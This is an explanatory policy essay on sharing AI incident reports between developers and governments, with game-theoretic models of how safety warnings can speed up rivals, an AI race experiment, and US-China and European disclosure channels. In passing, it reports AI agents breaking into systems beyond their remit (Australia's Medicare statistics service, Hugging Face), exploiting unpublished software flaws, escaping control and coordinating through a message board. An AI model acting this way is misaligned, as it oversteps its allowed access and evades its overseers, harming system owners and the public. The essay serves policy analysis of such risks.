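Chinese law also limits what companies can tell foreigners directly. A 2021 regulation requires the makers of software and network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. It also forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose agent had exploited an unpublished flaw in American software could therefore describe the flaw to the software's maker but not to a rival laboratory such as Anthropic.

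In October 2026 Chinese ministries also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to address the risk that AI could escape control. They said the controls would allow normal international exchanges, according to EconoTimes. A company's lawyers might still hesitate to send a detailed technical account abroad. A channel between governments could avoid some of these problems, since Chinese officials could approve the message and send it themselves.

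### A private warning and a public account

The September texts do not require either government to publish anything, so the channel could succeed at delivering private alerts about incidents without adding anything to the public account of them.

In an emergency, a private channel lets officials share details that would help other attackers if published, such as an unrepaired flaw, and admit mistakes without a domestic audience watching. It could also reduce the pressure for bans like those South Africa faced within days of announcing the Omicron variant. If a government privately warned Beijing about an escaped agent, Chinese politicians would have less reason to respond with a ban.

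The receiving government decides who else gets the information. Beijing could warn its hospitals and developers, or it could give the details only to its security services. The agreement also contains no public commitment to inform other countries. In June, an OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare statistics service, and a channel between only the United States and China would not have helped Australia.

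Outsiders also cannot check a private account. If Washington had privately sent Beijing OpenAI's July explanation of its agents' motive, Chinese officials would have received the same error and might never have seen METR's correction. The channel therefore needs a rule for follow-up messages, like the one in the 1986 nuclear convention.

Beijing learned at least as much about the 2026 incidents from publication as it could have from an early private notice. Anyone in China could read OpenAI's 37-page report and METR's findings on the day they appeared. The channel would be most useful during an attack, or when a developer would never publish the incident. It could also make publication less likely, since a government might consider its duty done after a private call and ask the company to stay quiet for diplomatic reasons.

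The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing that a public account should follow each serious alert once the danger has passed, perhaps within 90 days. Each would decide under its own law which details to leave out. This would be a bigger change for China, whose network operators report to officials, than for the United States, where several developers already publish their reports. It would also turn the channel from a crisis warning system into something much closer to mutual disclosure.

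### Wider promises, and the countries without a line

The consultant George Chen told the Associated Press that the US-China mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow", but most have little to build on. In a November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference rated 24 countries on incident reporting and found that under 30%, or at most seven, had stable arrangements. Even a stable system may define incidents narrowly, as California's does, so the countries that passed probably have weaker reporting than the rating suggests.

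Two European initiatives would include more governments. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the French or Canadian government could learn of some American incidents from a company even if the US government had not sent an alert.

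Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on disclosing risks and incidents, human oversight and independent checks. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign in Paris, but both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach them. However, Stan reports that Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain would have a better chance if it sought a promise from each country to disclose incidents under its own law, since Trump has rejected global rules but accepted a bilateral channel.

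## When a safety warning speeds up a rival

When a developer discloses a danger, a competitor may conclude that its own models probably share it and take more care. Or it may conclude that only an advanced laboratory could have discovered the danger, and hurry to catch up. Economists have modelled both reactions, and one experiment is relevant, but nobody has measured either reaction among frontier developers.

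### The Mythos announcement of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems. Competitors learned that the software needed urgent attention and that Anthropic had a model that could find the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

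*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026), a paper from Renmin University of China, uses this case to introduce a formal model of the problem. A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme, begun in February, that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work. Ding points out that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, though the timing suggests a response. Giving defenders more access is also different from speeding up research. Showing that OpenAI accelerated would require comparing its training runs and releases with its plans from before April, and those plans are private. Anthropic had also published some benchmark results alongside the warning, so rivals did not have to infer its progress from the danger alone.

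OpenAI has said that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is Ding's better evidence that developers react to each other's progress, though it involves no safety warning. A frontier developer can evidently redirect its work quickly on very little information.

Some evidence also supports the more hopeful reaction. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, connects the sudden alarm to that summer's incidents and to researchers' warnings. But a company gives up much less by supporting restraint in public than by delaying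 a training run, and Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

### How Ding's model works

The model has two laboratories, A and B, and events happen in this order:

1. A evaluates one of its models. It learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, how advanced its own research is, and how much a warning would cost to prepare. The cost includes outside validation and the removal of sensitive details.
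2. If A has evidence, it either publishes a warning or stays silent. It cannot fake a warning.
3. Defenders who see a warning protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software.
4. B sees only whether A has issued a warning. It then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run.

"Advanced" means that A has reached an important technical milestone but B could still catch up. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations reveal a danger. A is advanced in 70% of those cases and 10% of the others, so even a warning with no technical details is evidence that A is advanced.

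B gains 10 by accelerating if A is advanced, and nothing if A is not. B loses 3 by accelerating, and another 3 if the danger is real, because rushing then makes an accident more likely. After a warning, B therefore accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced. Without any news, B keeps to its plan because the chance that A is advanced is 22%.

A receives a "reporting return" from a warning, made up of the lower risk of an accident that would also hurt A and any outside reward, such as good publicity, a subsidy or a safe harbour. A loses a random amount between 0 and 12 in preparing the warning. If B accelerates, A loses a further 3 if A is advanced and 1 if it is not. Advanced laboratories have more reason to stay silent because they have a valuable lead to protect.

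In equilibrium, where neither laboratory can do better by changing its behaviour, B accelerates after some warnings but not others. If B accelerated after every warning, and the reporting return was 4, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only 44% of warnings would come from advanced ones, and accelerating would lose B money. If B never accelerated, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would miss a chance to profit by accelerating. B therefore accelerates just often enough to keep the advanced share at 60%, where it does equally well either way.

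### What happens when reporting pays more

The table applies Ding's numbers to 100,000 evaluations, with figures rounded. Of these evaluations, 20,000 reveal a danger (14,000 at advanced laboratories and 6,000 at others). Without warnings, there would be 3,600 accidents.

| | Public warnings only, return of 4 | Public warnings only, return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
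| Advanced laboratories that report | 2,545 (18%) | 4,667 (33%) | 4,375 (31%), a third of them in confidence |
| Other laboratories that report | 1,697 (28%) | 3,000 (50%) | 1,958 (33%) |
| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Accidents that defenders prevent | 127 | 230 | 176 |
| Accidents that acceleration adds | 103 | 307 | 16 |
| Net change in accidents | −24 | +77 | −159 |
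| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

Each public warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points because defenders act on it, but each time the rival accelerates in response, the chance rises by four points. Warnings therefore reduce accidents if the rival accelerates after fewer than three-quarters of them. At a return of 4, it accelerates after 61% of warnings, so they slightly reduce the chance of an accident. At a return of 7, it always accelerates, so each warning raises the chance by one point.

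Laboratories issue more warnings at the higher return, as a regulator would hope. But more of the advanced laboratories also choose to warn, which makes acceleration more attractive to B. B then accelerates more often, which discourages some of those laboratories from warning. The advanced share of laboratories that warn therefore rises only from 60% to 61%. A regulator who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and what kind of laboratory sent them would see almost no difference and could miss the faster race.

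Ding finds that accident risk is lowest at a return of about 2.5, where it falls by 0.039 points. Above 4.95, warnings do more harm than good. With no outside reward, the return is 0.75 and risk falls by 0.020 points. In the model, unrewarded warnings always reduce risk, because a laboratory would give something up to issue one only if it expected the warning to prevent more accidents than it caused. This result depends on both laboratories being exposed to the same accident. It could fail if a warning protected A's customers while B's rush endangered other people.

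In Ding's model, a very generous promise can draw out so many public warnings from advanced laboratories that the rival always accelerates, which is another reason to keep safe harbours narrow. But if the return is too small (below 1 in this example), everyone may stay silent, because B assumes that any warning must come from an advanced laboratory and would accelerate after it. Ding doubts that this silence would last, since laboratories that are not advanced would gain the most by breaking it, and B should realise that.

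### Why a confidential channel helps

Suppose that A can also report to defenders without B finding out. Ding assumes that this channel reaches fewer defenders, so each report lowers accident risk by two points instead of three, and A's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory therefore gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but loses 3 if a public warning leads B to accelerate. It will avoid public warnings once the chance of acceleration exceeds 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 8%.

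The confidential channel limits how often B accelerates after a public warning. If B accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel, and B would be racing against laboratories that were not ahead. So B accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, more laboratories report, and accident risk falls more than six times as far as with public warnings alone.

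Reports to California's emergency office or the European AI Office resemble Ding's confidential channel if officials pass useful warnings to defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's private warnings do not, because they go to competitors, and the US-China channel likewise informs the rival. Mutual disclosure always informs the rival, even when the public doesn't hear. Under the model, it is therefore better to share evidence of dangerous capabilities with officials and defenders first, and to tell competitors only what they need to protect themselves.

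Under the same assumptions, a law requiring laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would add 200 accidents per 100,000 evaluations. B would always accelerate, knowing that 70% of the reports came from advanced laboratories. If laboratories instead had to report every finding in confidence, even through the weaker channel, there would be 400 fewer accidents. Real laboratories might respond to either law by running fewer tests, which Ding raises but does not model.

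These figures come from invented inputs, so their direction is more informative than their size. The model also includes only one rival, which has room to speed up. A developer that is already using all its chips and staff cannot accelerate much in response to a warning. If A's lead were too large for B to close, learning of it could discourage B from competing at all.

### Dangerous capabilities and failures

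Ding's warnings concern what a model can do, but most of the incidents of 2026 were failures, in which a model did something its developer had not intended. If a laboratory reports a new hacking ability, a rival can infer that it has probably made progress. The rival can't infer this from a report that a laboratory left an internet connection open, because any laboratory could make that mistake.

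In the model, a warning never causes acceleration if the danger is only weakly linked to progress. Suppose that B, after reading about a failure, thought there was a 30% chance that the sender was advanced. B needs 60% to speed up, so it would keep to its plan. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police is an example of a danger with a weak link to progress. It came from a small AI model, and a competitor could learn from the mistake without seeing any reason to hurry.

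The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify, because the reports revealed both missed alarms and the abilities of an unreleased prototype. A competitor could have taken the incident as evidence of OpenAI's carelessness, its progress, or both. OpenAI then delayed its most advanced training runs, which might have tempted a rival to use the time to get ahead. Ding's model does not cover a rival taking advantage of such a delay.

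Developers can reduce the problem by leaving benchmark results out of incident reports and concentrating on causes, failed safeguards and repairs. They cannot remove it completely, because some of the facts that other developers need also show what the agents could do. For example, other developers needed to know that agents had used a message board to coordinate, because they might have to watch for the same behaviour.

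### Is it safer when rivals know less?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

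Two quantities determine how much teams cut corners. If *μ* is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, so teams gain less by being careless. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team dislikes losing. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The formulas give these disaster probabilities for two teams:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
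|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, full enmity (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. When capabilities are public, the leading team can calculate exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead over the second team, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and the danger is greatest when the race is close. In the second row, sharing information can still help teams that already know their own strength if enmity is low and skill matters little.

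This warning is about disclosing capabilities and does not apply directly to incident reports. The teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous carelessness is, so the model leaves out the main benefit disclosure is supposed to have, which is alerting a team to a risk it had underestimated. Each team also decides only once, so it cannot later reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one.

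Newer work looks more closely at what rivals can observe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how investment in safety changes when rivals' capabilities differ and information about them is incomplete. Biais, Landier and Vives (2026), in *The simple game theory of AI race*, also examine limits on what rivals can see. Both papers take these limits as given, whereas Ding lets the laboratory with the evidence decide whether to reveal it.

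Openness looks much better in a model where firms can keep responding to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

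If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels, both are possible, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose that two equally advanced firms would each increase their profits by 10% a year if both raced, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. Both would earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if racing brought a constant risk of disaster of at least 5% a year. A firm that thinks the risk is 2% will want to race even if it trusts its rival completely. An honest incident report that raised its estimate to 6% could change its mind.

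Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Pacing is then harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly breaks an understanding can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and the temptation to do so grows with the delay. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar difficulty when the risk is high. Firms then want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, but if they cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give up.

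These results conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues mainly because Armstrong's teams move only once, so they can use information only to calculate how much safety to sacrifice. A firm that moves repeatedly can also use it to catch a rival breaking an understanding. The repeated setting seems more realistic because AI companies often release models and change plans, though Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms cannot speed up safety research themselves.

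An incident report can reveal a hidden AI model, as the Hugging Face reports did. If rivals have already agreed to slow down, this helps them check that everyone is complying. Without such an agreement, they may learn only that they are behind, as in Ding's model. Disclosing capabilities is therefore safer after rivals have begun to show restraint than before.

### A race between people in an experiment

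*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They could see their opponent's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

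A race lasted at least five rounds, and after each later round it had a 20% chance of ending. The player who was further ahead won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. Each round also paid points directly:

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

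Players had a strong incentive to cheat a little. If both chose Safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 points. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and, even in the 90% group, face only a 10% chance of losing it. That player could expect about 99 points.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict participants' choices. People in both groups chose Unsafe somewhat less often than people in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

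The opponent's last choice mattered most. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 2.4 times as high, after accounting for position and the participant's own last choice. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers caution that it does not prove cause and effect. In a different regression that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

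The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed regression, participants who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (*p* = 0.048). The result was not significant without an adjustment for first-round choices. In a simpler regression, being ahead was associated with slightly *more* Unsafe choices.

Participants in the experiment could see everything their opponents had done, so it did not test disclosure, but it does suggest that people copy what they see. A report showing that a rival has been careless could therefore encourage carelessness, while one showing that a rival paused and repaired its safeguards could encourage caution. A developer that publishes an incident without explaining its response gives competitors only the worse example. The experiment also differs from AI development because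 a setback affected only the player who suffered it, whereas AI developers may have a common disaster to fear.

In the researchers' computer simulation, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum setback risk was low. When it was 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Another study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), put leading language models in the same kind of race and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. Simulated players may therefore be a poor guide to how human executives would behave.

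### When mutual disclosure can sustain itself

Copying can support honesty as well as carelessness if rivals deal with each other repeatedly. In an invented example, two developers exchange incident reports every three months, and each always has something to report. A developer loses *c* by disclosing, which includes legal trouble and any advantage the disclosure gives the rival, and gains *g* from the rival's report. The next round is worth *δ* times the present one, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. If either developer discovers that the other has concealed an incident, the exchange ends for good.

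A developer that conceals an incident saves *c* now. If the rival discovers this, the developer loses the net benefit of every later exchange, worth *δ*(*g* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. Honesty therefore pays if the probability of discovery in each round, *m*, satisfies

*m* ≥ *c*(1 − *δ*) / (*δ*(*g* − *c*))

With *c* = 2, *g* = 5 and *δ* = 0.8, concealment saves 2 and puts 12 at risk, so a one-in-six chance of discovery is enough to deter the developer from concealing. The required chance rises quickly when conditions change.

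| Change to the example | Lowest chance of discovery that keeps a developer honest |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Disclosure costs 3, for instance because of lawsuits | 38% |
| The rival's reports are worth only 3 | 50% |
| The next round is worth only half as much as this one (*δ* = 0.5) | 67% |
| Discovery suspends the exchange for four rounds instead of ending it | 28% |

A developer close to winning the race has a low *δ*, because it does not expect to need its rival's reports for much longer. It may also have a high *c*, since in Ding's account advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up. The exchange is therefore most likely to break down late in a race, when a serious incident could do the most damage.

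The condition must also hold for both sides. If American developers send detailed reports and Chinese developers send brief ones, *g* is small for the Americans, and they may stop reporting even if the Chinese developers are satisfied. Common reporting criteria would make the reports more equal in value, and audits and whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery.

The formula ignores the risk that one developer may wrongly accuse the other of concealment, which under permanent punishment would end the exchange. At a 5% chance per round, the exchange would last about 20 rounds on average, or five years. Suspending the exchange temporarily would let it survive such mistakes but requires better detection, as the last row shows. The two sides could also investigate a suspicion before acting on it.

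### The prize and the power to continue

Even a completely honest exchange does not reduce the prize for winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the prize affects safety through enmity, because a team that would lose everything to a rival takes greater risks. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the model to study a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose two teams at full enmity pledge half of the winnings to causes they value as much as their own success. Enmity then falls by half because losing is less painful, and in the public-information example above, the probability of disaster falls from 42% to 23% without any new disclosure.

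*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to end up worse off if they succeed. These firms already understand the danger, so another report would not necessarily stop them. The paper suggests that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can help in some circumstances.

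States may be competing for power as well as profit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world. In Donald Trump's words, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes this could accept an honest report of a loss of control and still conclude that letting the other country win would be worse. Rendall and colleagues answer that a race could also end in war or in humans losing control, and they see little sign so far that China is set on racing to superintelligence. Incident reports can support their point about control, but they do not make winning seem less valuable to a leader who expects to keep control.

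Disclosure also leaves a developer free to continue after an incident. A detailed report to every competitor would not have stopped OpenAI from restarting its hacking tests in July. A pause may not be enough either, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities already ahead of safety research keep creating risk during a pause until safety catches up.

A regulator that reads an alarming report needs a separate legal power to act on it, such as the power to order an emergency shutdown, which advisers have recommended in California. A foreign government has no such power over a developer in another country. If Chinese officials thought that an American developer had restarted a dangerous system too soon, they could complain to Washington, block the system from Chinese networks or speed up their own country's work.
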